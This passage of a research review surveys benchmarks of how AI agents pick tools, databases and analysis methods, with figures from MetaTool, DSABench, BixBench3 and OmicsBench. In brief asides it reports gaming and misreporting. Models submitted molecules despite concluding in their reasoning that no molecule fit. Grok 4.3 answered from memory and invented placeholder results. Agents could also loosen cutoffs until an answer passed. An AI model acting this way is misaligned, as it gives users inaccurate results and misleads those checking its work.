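A more practical selector works without knowing the correct answer. When the model is unsure between its top candidates, the selector takes the three most likely tools and picks the one that received the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0 to 89.9 per cent, correcting 128 wrong choices and making 21 correct ones wrong. On a second general benchmark, Seal-Tools, accuracy rose from 75.9 to 90.7 per cent. The extra step takes about a fifth as long as the model takes to write its answer.

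Its use is limited in several ways:

- When the models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool 92.9 per cent of the time, so many of the 198 failures came from the way Chen made them choose.
- The selector chooses the tool's name but not its parameters. When Chen scored complete calls, forcing the name in this way did 19 points worse than letting the model write freely. Passing the selector's choice to the model as a hint gained 1.8 points, which could be chance.
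- In a simulated airline service that takes several steps, the selector lowered accuracy by 27 points.
- It needs access to the model's internal weights, which companies don't provide for closed models such as GPT and Claude.

None of the tasks involved scientific tools, but the result is still a reason not to expect too much from reordering a shortlist, at least for small models. Shortening the list looks more promising, because in a separate test that Chen built from simple everyday tools, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 55 to 37 per cent when the list grew from 12 tools to 20.

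### Giving tools the names a model expects

Models also pick wrongly because a tool's name isn't the one they would expect. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, sorted the mistakes of Llama-3.1-8B on MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools, into three kinds. They then renamed the tools with their own method, PA-Tool, and counted the mistakes again:

| Kind of mistake | What the model does | Reduction after renaming |
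|---|---|---|
| Schema misalignment | Calls a plausible tool that doesn't exist | 80.0% |
| Functional confusion | Calls a real tool with a similar purpose | 24.0% |
| Context misunderstanding | Calls an unrelated tool | 18.8% |

Calling gnomAD instead of ClinVar would be functional confusion. The remedy works best on invented tools, which are also the easiest mistakes to notice.

PA-Tool gives the model a tool's description and asks it to suggest a name 32 times, with some randomness. It then scores each suggestion, s, by counting the others that are nearly the same:

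score(s) = number of other suggestions within d edits of s, where d = 0.2 × length of the longest suggestion

An edit adds, removes or changes one character. Suppose the model suggests `search_variants`, `search_variant` and `find_variants`. The longest has 15 characters, so the limit is 3 edits. The first two differ by one character, so each scores 1, while the third is too far from both and scores 0. PA-Tool breaks the tie by taking the name closest to the one the model writes without randomness. The idea is that a model repeatedly produces similar names when it saw such names often in training. The model then uses the new names, and a lookup table translates them back to the real ones.

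Renaming raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.5 to 70.4 per cent when the model had to choose between similar tools, and from 78.7 to 88.3 per cent when it needed several. On RoTBench, which has 568 tools but only 105 test cases, accuracy rose from 58.1 to 68.6 per cent, a gain of 11 cases. But Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse after renaming on requests that needed several tools.

Simpler ways of renaming tools came close to PA-Tool and sometimes beat it. Using the name that the model suggested most often beat PA-Tool on three of MetaTool's four tests with Qwen2.5-7B. Names written by two people with software experience did nearly as well as PA-Tool's for Llama-3.1-8B, and did better on two of the tests for Qwen2.5-3B. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from replacing obscure names. For example, `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into decorative lettering, became `ascii_converter`.

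The gain was also much smaller in complete tasks. On τ-Bench, which simulates conversations with a shop's customers, calls to nonexistent tools fell from 115 to 98, or by 15 per cent rather than 80. Llama-3.1-8B completed 11.1 per cent of tasks, up from 9.7 per cent. Lee and colleagues also found smaller average gains for larger models, which call nonexistent tools less often.

Renaming tools carries a risk in science that these benchmarks don't test. Models learn about databases such as ClinVar and CIViC in training, so the names alone provide a lot of information. If both were renamed to something like `search_variants`, the names would no longer indicate that one covers inherited disease and the other covers cancer. PA-Tool prevents two tools from getting the same name, but it can't guarantee that the new names preserve such distinctions. For well-known databases, keeping the name and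 improving the description would be safer.

Software can also prevent a model from inventing tool names by restricting it to names that exist. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on RoTBench from 49.5 to 78.1 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent for renaming, although results on MetaTool were mixed. The model can still choose the wrong tool. Where it would have called a nonexistent tool and received an error message, it may now call a real but unsuitable one and get a plausible result.

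### When no tool fits

A retriever that returns the five closest tools returns five even if none can do the job. The agent then has to recognise that it shouldn't use any of them. MetaTool tests this with requests for which the list contains no suitable tool:

| Model | Correctly declined (%) | After renaming with PA-Tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 66.0 |
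| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.3 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2 | – |

Even the best of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, made a mistake on about one request in ten. The gains from renaming suggest that unclear names caused some of the mistakes, since a model can't identify a tool as unsuitable without information about what it does.

Training a model on examples of tool use, known as fine-tuning, helped less here than might be expected. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,500 MetaTool examples, then on twice as many, and tested both versions on a sample of the remaining cases. The table gives the percentage correct:

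| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing for a given user and situation | Recognising that no tool fits | RoTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Renamed tools | 75.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 77.6 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Fine-tuned on twice the data | 80.3 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Fine-tuned, with renamed tools | 80.8 | 57.1 | 65.7 |

Fine-tuning made the model better at choosing tools for particular users, but barely better at declining requests that no tool could handle. On those requests, renaming had raised accuracy to 67.2 per cent, but it fell back to 57.1 per cent after fine-tuning. Training that mostly rewards picking a tool may make a model more likely to pick one. Doubling the training data also slightly reduced accuracy on RoTBench, whose tools the model hadn't seen in training, though by only two cases. A laboratory that trains a model on its own tools should therefore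 include requests that none of them can handle, and test the model again whenever it adds new tools.

Current models still have trouble with the related problem of recognising that a task has no solution. Seven of the molecular design tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark had conditions that no molecule could satisfy, so the correct response was to submit nothing. The 14 models, most of them released in 2026, submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts. Some did so even after concluding in their reasoning that a condition "cannot be satisfied". A better tool or shortlist would have made no difference in those attempts. A program that checks each submission against the stated conditions could catch such answers, if the conditions are as explicit as they were in these tasks.

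## Tests in which the data source must be found

An agent often has a single tool for running queries and dozens of databases it could run them on. Most tests of database queries name the database in advance, so they don't test whether the agent can choose the right one. The two tests that examine this choice most closely use general public data and simulated shop records. Other tests use scientific data sources, but they separate the causes of failure less well.

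### Finding the databases behind a request

Luo, Wu and Xu (2026), in *DSABench*, give an agent a request in plain English and a catalogue of 11 to 166 databases, 66 on average. The agent can search descriptions of the tables, columns and contents, but it sees coded labels instead of the databases' names. The correct databases and the reference queries stay hidden. The databases come from three public collections for testing SQL and cover subjects such as films, ice hockey and recipes. The 815 tasks fall into five types:

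| Type | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 92 | Find the one database that holds the answer |
| Parallel | 305 | Query several databases independently |
| Sequential | 22 | Use the result of one query in another |
| Exploratory | 291 | Work out which databases cover an indirect request |
| Interactive | 105 | Find out which of two meanings the user intends, as each needs a different source |

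Luo and colleagues first chose the databases and queries for each task, then had a language model write a request that required them. Reviewers judged each request twice, first with only the information an agent would have and then with access to the answers.

In one sequential task, with 22 databases in its catalogue, the agent must report the types of vocals in a song that has the same title as a film. The request identifies the film only by its rental price of 0.99 and its stock of fewer than three copies. The agent has to find a film rental database and a music database. It queries the first for the title, "Badlands", then queries the second for the vocal types of the song with that title.

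The agent needs the film database to find the title and the music database to look up the vocals for that title. It fails if it queries both at the same time, because the music query needs the title that the film query returns. If it leaves the title out, the music database returns the vocals for every song, which is a valid table but the wrong answer.

### From the right databases to a finished task

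The best scores fall steeply as the test requires more of the work to be right:

| What had to be right | Best score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The exact set of databases | 60.55% | GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing databases only, no questions to the user |
| The set, the type of task and any dependencies | 34.66% | Claude Opus 5, same experiment |
| All of these and the result of every query | 16.99% | Claude Opus 5, separate experiment, one question allowed, best of 12 set-ups |

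In the first two rows, the models used Hermes, a search routine in which the model splits the request into separate needs and looks for evidence on each, in up to 30 turns. Both models now have successors. The best result in the last row overstates typical performance, because Claude Opus 5's median over the 12 set-ups was 13.25 per cent, and 7.98 per cent when it couldn't ask a question.

The three figures come from different models and experiments, so the differences between them don't show how much is lost at each stage. Luo and colleagues also followed individual set-ups through all the stages. Claude Opus 5, using Hermes and asking no questions, found the right databases in 482.5 of the 815 tasks, the right structure in 282 and the right result for every query in 94. The first count includes a half because they scored each interactive task once for each meaning.

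Much of the drop from 482.5 to 282 tasks may not matter to a user. Only the 22 sequential tasks contain a dependency for the agent to find, so in at least 178 of the 200.5 lost tasks the agent must have given the wrong type or invented a dependency. An agent that calls an exploratory task "parallel" loses the point even if it runs the right queries. Luo and colleagues can't separate wrong labels from wrong dependencies in their results, so 34.66 per cent is a poor estimate of how often agents understand how databases are related.

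The drop from 282 to 94 is more serious, because here the queries returned the wrong data. But some of the requests are also flawed. One exploratory task asks for film titles from before 2000 without mentioning a limit, but its reference query returns only five, so an agent that listed all the films would fail. Luo and colleagues found several such mismatches between request and reference query but don't estimate how common they are. The score also covers only the query results, not mistakes in the written answer.

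### Why finding most of the sources isn't enough

A search that finds 84 per cent of the required databases sounds fairly reliable. For parallel tasks, a shortlist of ten contained 83.8 per cent of the required databases, but all of them in only 61.0 per cent of tasks. This is the same gap as the one between recall and completeness for shortlists of tools, and simple arithmetic explains most of it. If a task needs three databases and the search finds each with a probability of 0.84, independently of the others, it finds all three with a probability of

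0.84³ ≈ 0.59

The benchmark's tasks list 2.94 databases on average, so three is a reasonable number to assume. The same calculation fits other groups of tasks well (all figures are percentages, and the groups overlap):

| Tasks | Databases found | Tasks with all databases found | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 83.8 | 61.0 | 59 (three databases) |
| Exploratory | 76.6 | 44.7 | 45 (three databases) |
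| Any type, four or five databases | 79.8 | 40.8 | 41 to 32 |
| Any type, six or more databases | 61.5 | 3.9 | 5 to 2 |

A search would have to find each database about 96.5 per cent of the time to find all three for 90 per cent of three-database tasks. Tasks that need more sources require an even higher rate. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes LakeQA, a test over about 40 million documents from Wikipedia and Data.gov, the US government's open data site. Its tasks need 7.67 documents on average. A single search that found each document 84 per cent of the time would find all of them about a quarter of the time.

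An agent can search more than once, so these figures aren't an upper limit. Averaged over seven models, a method that chose databases after a fixed set of lookups selected exactly the required databases in 22 per cent of tasks. A general agent that could keep searching did so in 41 per cent, and Hermes in 54 per cent. The methods differed in both their instructions and the amount of evidence they used, so the cause of the gain isn't certain. The gain is consistent with the tool library experiments, in which running a separate search for each need helped. The best of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes, still missed 21 per cent of the required databases on average, and 14 per cent of those it selected were unnecessary.

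### Asking the user

Sometimes searching cannot identify the source because the request has two meanings. In one interactive task, the user asks how many courses "the department" offers. The answer is in one college's database if the user means Physics and in another's if they mean Computer Information Systems.

Luo and colleagues compared agents that never asked a question with agents that could ask one. Without a question, the four models found the exact source 18 to 20 per cent of the time. An agent that always picked one of the two meanings and found its database would have scored 50 per cent. With one question, the models reached 58 to 61 per cent, a gain of 39.8 to 43.2 percentage points. The answer turned a correct choice into a wrong one in at most 2.5 per cent of the cases where the agent asked.

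That is a large effect for one question, but the simulated user was easier to deal with than a real one. Every task had two possible meanings, fixed in advance and weighted equally. If the agent asked about the right detail, the user answered clearly and correctly. When the wording didn't match the expected question, a language model judged whether it was close enough. A real scientist might mean something else, or might not know which of two databases has the data they want.

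All 105 tasks were ambiguous, so the comparison also doesn't show how often an agent would ask the user needless questions about a clear request. In Hammad and Nojiri's particle physics workflow, most of the questions were about choices the user had already made.

The effect on the whole benchmark is smaller because interactive tasks make up only 13 per cent of it. Claude Opus 5 completed 38 per cent of these tasks with a question and none without one, partly because it had to label them as interactive. The difference adds 4.9 points to its overall score, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in its median from 7.98 to 13.25 per cent.

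### Choosing the wrong source or misusing the right one

A wrong answer can come from choosing the wrong database or from querying the right one badly, and these errors need different fixes. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*. Their benchmark, RetailBridge, has 1,680 questions about a simulated retail business whose records are spread over five tables and three collections of text. One question asks for the average review rating of the seller who presented a particular brand of tinned vegetables, so the agent must find the seller in the sales records before looking up the reviews.

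Ten models answered the questions within the same system, which described the sources to them and helped repair failed steps. For each model, Choi and colleagues compared the sources it queried with the required ones, using F1, and had another model judge its answers. The last two columns cover questions that take three steps but need only one source:

| Model | Source F1, all questions | Correct answers (%) | Source F1, three steps in one source | Correct answers (%) |
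|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.658 | 51.1 | 0.647 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.640 | 50.8 | 0.608 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.604 | 49.8 | 0.545 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.594 | 39.0 | 0.640 | 27.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.337 | 25.5 | 0.250 | 15.8 |

Gemma and Qwen3.6-Flash chose sources about equally well overall, but Gemma's answer accuracy was 11 points higher. On the three-step questions, Qwen3.6-Flash chose sources better than Gemma but still gave fewer correct answers. Qwen3.6-Flash mainly fails at using a source after finding it. Kimi-K2.5 mostly fails earlier, by querying the wrong sources, so a better query writer would help it much less than it would help Qwen3.6-Flash.

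Source F1 is only a rough measure of this. On the easiest questions, which need one source and one step, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an F1 of 0.72 but answered 76 per cent correctly. Some of the sources that lowered its F1 must have been harmless extras or other places to find the same fact.

Choi and colleagues estimate that answer accuracy is about 70 per cent of source F1 for strong models and under 50 per cent for weak ones. Those ratios match the results on the hardest questions, which take three steps across several sources. The gap is narrower over the whole benchmark, where the ratio is about 78 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus and 69 per cent for the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B.

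DSABench suggests that agents can choose the right database but ask it the wrong question. When the system sent the user's whole request to every selected database, 8 to 12 per cent of the required queries returned the right result, compared with 16 to 22 per cent when the agent wrote a separate question for each database. The share of tasks completed correctly hardly improved, from about 7 per cent to between 7 and 10 per cent, because one wrong query is enough to fail a task. With the reference questions, 34 to 44 per cent of queries were right, but some of those questions included conditions missing from the user's request, so agents couldn't have matched them.

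### Tests on biological databases

*LABBench2* is the broadest test of access to biological databases. To choose the databases, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) had a language model identify where the data in 1,000 recent biology preprints came from or was deposited. Experts then edited and expanded the list and wrote 86 questions that cover 43 sources. They aimed for obscure details so that a model couldn't answer from its training.

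These questions remained among the hardest in the benchmark, even for models with web search and code. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old. Web search greatly improved answers from papers, patents and clinical trials, which are ordinary text. Databases are harder to search for reasons such as their own identifiers and records with similar names. But Laurent and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a failure could mean that the model chose the wrong database, couldn't reach the record or misread it.

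A test can isolate the choice of data source by including a wrong one. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) adds decoys to the input files of bioinformatics tasks. In one task, the agent must identify viruses in a sample, and the decoy is the genome of a beluga whale. An agent that uses the whale genome has made a wrong-source error regardless of its final answer, and its trace will show the error.

### Tests on collections of research files

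Scientists also keep data in large folders of files with similar names and contents. KramaBench, as *OGDA* (2026) describes it, has 104 analysis tasks over about 1,700 files from 24 sources. Zhang, Arık and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning*, converted the files into tables and scored whether a system selected the ones used in the reference solution. They compared three methods:

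- A single search ranked the tables by embedding.
- A single prompt gave the model the column names and sample rows of up to 100 tables.
- Their own agent, Metadata Reasoner, searched repeatedly and read summaries of the tables. It could also check whether a table contained a given value and whether two tables could be joined.

The table gives F1 in per cent for the five fields other than law, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model for the last method:

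| Field | Tables | Tables needed per task | Single search | Single prompt | Metadata Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 1,498 | 17.2 | 32.8 | 12.5 | 85.9 |
| Environment | 36 | 7.9 | 45.6 | 94.8 | 93.9 |
| Biomedicine | 29 | 2.0 | 50.4 | 90.9 | 88.2 |
| Wildfire | 21 | 1.7 | 58.3 | 87.0 | 97.1 |
| Archaeology | 5 | 1.5 | 79.2 | 95.0 | 94.4 |

When a collection had a few dozen tables, showing the model all of it worked about as well as the agent. Searching step by step helped in astronomy, where the prompt could hold only a small part of the collection. Each field has between 9 and 21 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

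Many of the astronomy tables are nearly identical. For example, `0309geomag_forecast` contains a forecast of geomagnetic activity for 10 to 12 March, and `0310geomag_forecast` contains one for 11 to 13 March. Their columns have the same structure, and the date in each name is the day before the forecast period begins. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare related tables and write descriptions that stress the differences. With these descriptions, a search that returned five tables found 70.7 per cent of the required tables across all six fields, compared with 62.1 per cent when the model summarised each table on its own.

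They also examined the 25 tasks on which the agent's selection wasn't perfect:

| What happened | Tasks | Share of the lost F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The right table depended on a value not yet calculated | 5 | 31 |
| Chose one national table instead of the same data split by state | 4 | 30 |
| Chose a different set that also answers the question | 6 | 21 |
| Left out a required table | 3 | 11 |
| Added an unnecessary table | 7 | 7 |

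About half of the lost score therefore comes from selections that were probably fine but differed from the reference. An agent can't answer correctly without a required table, but agents left one out in only three tasks.

The largest group of tests has the same structure as the film and song example. One task asks about water quality at a beach in the wettest summer on record, so the agent has to find the wettest year in the rainfall data before it can choose that year's table of water tests. An agent that must name all its sources at the start can only guess the year or take every table. When Zhang and colleagues let Metadata Reasoner request values such as the wettest year from the agent running the analysis, the share of correct answers on tasks of this kind rose from 79.0 to 84.3 per cent. The comparison had only ten such tasks, so the gain amounts to about half a task.

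Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Metadata Reasoner could choose between good and bad copies of a table, this time with general databases. They added incomplete, damaged and duplicated versions, and the agent never selected one. However, the descriptions labelled the bad copies with phrases such as "Dirty STG version", so the result shows that the agent reads such labels but not that it would notice an unlabelled bad copy.

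### Choosing between Earth observation products

Choosing from NASA's catalogue is harder, because several datasets may suit the same study. In *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to turn the abstracts of over 10,000 highly cited papers into requests that a researcher might make. The correct answers were the datasets that each paper cited, out of 8,058 in the catalogue.

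An ordinary embedding search found 8 per cent of the cited datasets in its top ten, and a keyword search found 11 per cent. A scorer trained on similar requests, combined with the keyword search, found 43 per cent. Language models then reordered the top ten, which can't add a missing dataset but can move a correct one up. The score for this step is the average, across requests, of 1 divided by the position of the first correct dataset. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it from 0.301 to 0.350 on 600 requests. Letting the model also search the web and look up papers raised the score from 0.367 to 0.388 on a smaller set of 200 requests, at five to ten times the cost. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether that gain could be due to chance, and they note that the model might simply have found the paper the request was based on.

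The true rate of wrong choices is lower than these scores suggest. TRMM, IMERG and CMORPH all estimate rainfall, but a paper usually cites only the one it used, so the others count as errors. Yu and colleagues therefore had another model judge whether each dataset measured the requested variable. By that standard, 29 per cent of the top five results from the best search were relevant, so incomplete reference answers don't explain all the failures. The standard is lenient in that it ignores whether a dataset covers the right years or region.

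### A reference version that nobody specified

One widely used set of genomics questions gives a DNA sequence and asks for its position in the human genome. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) points out that the questions never specified which version of the reference genome to use, so nobody could check an exact position. Earlier scorers gave half a mark for an answer with the right chromosome but the wrong position.

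Under that rule, an agent that never found the right position could still score 0.5. Most of the scores for this task in *Beyond GeneGPT* were between 0.44 and 0.48, about what an agent would get if it nearly always found the right chromosome but hardly ever the right position. In its error analysis, the paper classifies 49 of the 50 alignment questions as cases where the agent used the right tools but the data it got back lacked the detail needed for an answer.

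The same analysis classifies confusion between the databases "gene" and "omim" (a catalogue of genetic disorders) as a parameter error, so a count of wrong-tool errors would not include it.

*Nano Bio-Agents* chose one reference genome and recalculated the correct positions with a program, so a scorer can check the exact position and see when an agent has used coordinates from another version of the genome.

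## Step-by-step reviews of complete analyses

When an agent reports the wrong set of genes, the final score doesn't show whether it read the wrong file, ran an unsuitable test or applied the wrong cutoff. Rawat and Flek could tell wrong settings from wrong calculations in their cosmology runs because a program compared the settings with a reference solution. A complete analysis usually has too many steps for such a program, so someone has to read the trace and label the errors.

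People rarely do these reviews by hand, because a trace can run to hundreds of steps. Developers usually give each trace to a second language model, called a judge, with a list of error types and an instruction to cite evidence for every label.

### Repeating published studies

In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published biology studies and asked them to redo the analyses. The tasks require 138 outputs in total, such as tables of gene activity. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and 695 model turns.

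The prompts are very specific. In one task, the model must produce 14 tables on worms that lack a working copy of the gene *tcer-1*. The prompt specifies the programs for cleaning the sequencing data (fastp), counting the reads (RSEM) and comparing the groups (DESeq2). It also gives the cutoffs for counting a change as real and requires each comparison to show the mutant worms relative to normal ones.

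A program then compares each output with the published one. For a table of counts, it multiplies the F1 for the rows, the F1 for the columns, and the concordance of the values, a measure that Rawat and Flek also used. An output passes if the product is at least 0.80, and the task score is the share of outputs that pass. An output with 0.92 on all three measures has a product of 0.78 and fails.

Koch and colleagues set this threshold after experts had rated 25 outputs. Those that kept the main biological meaning of the published result scored 0.80 on average, so some outputs that the experts accepted must have scored lower. The benchmark therefore probably fails some sound work.

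GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 0.48. The leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) now includes newer models, and the best of them, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 0.523.

Claude Opus 5 came seventh with 0.41, largely because it broke the required file format in three tasks. In one, it replaced the required column names with its own, and the scoring program treated the columns as missing. With those three tasks excluded for every model, Opus 5 came second with 0.455, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.458. A laboratory could fix the column names in minutes, but the average score doesn't reflect how easy the fix is.

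### What the judge labelled

GPT-5.5 acted as the judge. For each run, it received the prompt, a shortened trace, the agent's own report on its methods, samples of the outputs, and the grades. It could assign up to ten labels. Four of them concern the choice of method or data:

| Label | Meaning | Closest term in this report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method substitution | The agent used a materially different tool or statistical approach from the one in the prompt | Wrong-tool error |
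| Method misconfigured | The agent used the required method, but with materially different parameters, comparisons, references or filters | Parameter error |
| Incomplete data | The agent analysed fewer samples, conditions or features than the prompt specified | Wrong-source error |
| Input misinterpretation | The agent misread the supplied data or mixed up the samples | None |

In the worm task, counting reads with a program other than RSEM would be a wrong method substitution. Running DESeq2 with the mutant worms as the reference group would be a misconfigured method and would reverse the sign of every change.

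Koch and colleagues chart each label's share for each model but give no overall figure for either method label. They found that runs in the lowest-scoring quarter were about twice as likely as runs in general to stop early, and 2.2 times as likely to repeat a failing command without changing anything important. Misconfigured methods were less common in that quarter than in general, probably because an agent has to get well into an analysis before it can misconfigure a method. As agents get better at finishing analyses, method errors could therefore make up a growing share of their labels even if their choices of method don't get worse.

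The three best models received between 31 and 51 labels each over the 20 tasks, and the two worst received 102 and 117. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the number of labels and the average score was −0.92. This probably overstates how well the labels explain the scores, because the judge had seen the grades and may have searched failed runs more thoroughly for faults.

Developers can avoid this problem by hiding the result from the judge. In *LoLBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on large software systems, the judge sees neither the outcome nor the reference solution, and it must cite the steps that support each label. The judge handles only the 6 error types that require understanding the text, while fixed rules detect the other 18.

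### When "wrong" means "not as instructed"

A judge needs something to compare a method with before calling it wrong. Koch and colleagues name the methods in the prompt because an agent that chose a valid alternative could otherwise get a low score only because its numbers differed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) confirms this risk in an audit of 50 tasks from the older BixBench, 17 of which independent experts had already revised. The most common problem was vague instructions combined with scoring rules that accepted only one way of doing the analysis.

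In BixBench3, "wrong method substitution" means that the agent departed from its instructions, so the labels measure how well agents follow a plan rather than how well they would choose a method themselves. An agent that replaced DESeq2 with another standard program could get the label, even though many biologists would accept the swap. An agent that faithfully repeated a mistake in the original study would get no method label.

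An agent might also change methods because it couldn't install the right program. Agents in this test could download software and reference data, although a language model screened unusual requests and refused any that might reveal the answers. The list has a separate label for software the agent couldn't get to work, but a run can have both labels, and a count of substitutions doesn't show how many were deliberate.

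The prompt also told agents to disclose every substitution, skipped step and failed command in their methods report. This takes little effort and would be useful in ordinary work, because a scientist can check a disclosed substitution. Disclosure doesn't help with choices that the agent fails to recognise as departures.

### Sorting failures without a fixed list

A judge with a fixed list of error types can only find errors of those types. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) used a fixed list and then a second method that derives new types from the failures. The benchmark has 97 tasks made up of 662 subtasks, which the agent receives one at a time in a single session. The 12 models had average scores between 0.43 and 0.57.

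One task uses data from human kidney cells. In the first subtask, the agent must find the 15 genes whose activity rises most in a rare group of cells and the 15 whose activity falls most. The instructions specify which genes to test and that they should be ranked by the size of the change. An agent that ranked them by p-value instead could submit the wrong list even though the test itself was legitimate.

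The analysis covers every attempt that scored below 0.7 on a sample of 150 subtasks. It has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, as the judge, reads the trace, the submitted answer, the correct answer and the score. It writes two or three sentences on what the agent did and how that led to its answer.
2. It rewrites this account as one sentence without the names of genes, diseases or files, so that similar failures in different tasks read alike.
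3. A program converts each sentence into an embedding and groups the ones that lie close together. It leaves isolated sentences ungrouped.
4. The judge names each group after reading its most typical sentences. Shaked and Nagisetty then edited the names and sorted the groups into families.

The result was 12 types of failure in five families. The table gives each family's share of the grouped failures, as a range across the models. It leaves out Grok 4.3, whose pattern was very different:

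| Family | Example | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted too much | Took the same number of top genes from every group of cells, when the subtask asked for the few that set each group apart | 37–55 |
| Used its own criterion | Tested only a list of candidate genes that it had written itself | 22–34 |
| Used another procedure | Counted significant genes without correcting for the number of tests | 10–16 |
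| Used remembered facts | Added well-known marker genes that the data did not support | 3–15 |
| Submitted too little | Filtered two datasets so strictly that almost no genes were left in both | 4–12 |

Half of Grok 4.3's grouped failures were answers it wrote from memory without opening the data. Such answers made up at most 7 per cent of any other model's grouped failures. The pattern was similar in the labels from the judge's fixed list, where 20 per cent of Grok 4.3's were for invented or placeholder results, compared with at most 7 per cent for any other model.

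The shares in the table are percentages of the failures that fall into the 12 types, which cover only 42 per cent of the failed attempts. If that proportion held for every model, agents using their own criterion would account for 9 to 14 per cent of all failures, those using another procedure for 4 to 7 per cent, and those using remembered facts for 1 to 6 per cent. Most of the remaining failures were too unusual to form a group. A group needed at least 60 members and each subtask had at most 42 attempts, so a mistake that agents made on only one subtask could not form a group.

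The families also overlap. In one type of error in the "submitted too much" family, agents picked genes by matching keywords in gene names instead of running the required statistical test. In this report's terms, that is a wrong-tool error that led to extra genes. If errors were sorted by cause, the shares for criteria and procedures would be larger.

Shaked and Nagisetty set aside three other groups because those groups "captured no failure of the agents". Two consisted of tool outages. The third combined attempts that ran out of time with attempts that used gene positions from the wrong genome version, all at a single task. The ABCA4 example involves the same kind of error, so the five families leave out some failures that are important to this report.

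### How far to trust these labels

Shaked and Nagisetty tested the judge by having it label 100 failed attempts twice with the fixed list. The two rounds agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a judge can make the same mistake twice, and nobody compared its labels with those of human experts. The judge, Opus 5, was also one of the models tested, though it saw the traces with the model names removed.

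The judge's instructions also barred it from using its own knowledge of biology to question the answer key. In BixBench3, the wrong-method label means a departure from the prompt, but in OmicsBench it means a departure from the reference analysis, which the agent never sees. Some subtasks leave the method open. For instance, a later subtask on the kidney cells is to identify which regulatory proteins become more or less active, with one program suggested only as an example. An agent that chose another reasonable method and got a different answer could still receive the label.

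The agents had no network access, which probably affected their choice of methods. They couldn't install a missing program, look up its documentation or download a reference database. If the standard collection of gene functions was missing, an agent could only improvise, for example by matching keywords or relying on memory. The judge's definition of a wrong method explicitly includes such substitutes, so the results can't be used to distinguish agents that preferred a shortcut from agents that had no alternative. They also provide almost no evidence about how agents choose between outside databases, because the agents couldn't reach any.

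In a second set of runs, agents whose answer scored below 0.7 were told so and could try again, up to three attempts in all. Average scores rose by 0.09 to 0.13. Part of that gain may come from guessing, since an agent can loosen a cutoff until its list passes. Shaked and Nagisetty treat the gain as an upper limit. The feedback also requires an answer key, which a scientist with a new question doesn't have.

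### The first error in each analysis

In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) label only the first error in each wrong answer, so that the consequences of an early mistake aren't counted as separate errors. They tested 15 models, mainly on questions about artificial datasets generated from known equations by a program that could also compute each correct answer. The models used no tools. They wrote out their reasoning and a final answer, and the labels are based on the reasoning.

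| First error | What the model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the question asks |
| Variable | Which measurements to use |
| Function | Which method to use, or how to apply it |
| Relationship | Whether and how the variables affect each other |
| Conclusion | What the analysis supports |

The error rate for each type is the number of such errors divided by the number of answers in which that type could occur.

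Better models made fewer scope and variable errors. The two smallest Llama models often chose the wrong variables in more than 30 per cent of cases, while stronger models did so much less often. Method errors persisted and were the main problem for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, among others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer method errors but more often misjudged how the variables were related.

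Method errors were most common in prediction questions, at 37.7 per cent. In biology the rate was 29.8 per cent, and models tended to use a generic statistical procedure where the problem needed a specialised one. The same habit would lead to a wrong-tool error in scientific software.

Counting only the first error in each analysis can make later errors seem to persist as models improve. Suppose two models each choose the wrong method in 30 per cent of the analyses where they chose the right variables. The weaker model gets the variables wrong in 30 of 100 questions and makes 21 method errors in the remaining 70. The stronger model gets the variables wrong in only 10 and makes 27 method errors in the remaining 90. The stronger model has more method errors although it is no worse at choosing methods. Dividing each count by the number of analyses that reached the method step would give 30 per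 cent for both. Shi and colleagues don't explain in detail how they decided where an error "could occur", so it is unclear whether the published rates avoid this problem.

The models' lack of tools is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to agents. A function error can mean that the model chose the wrong method or that it chose the right one and applied the formula badly. Software would prevent many of the formula mistakes, so an agent that can run code might make far fewer function errors, though it would still have to choose the method.

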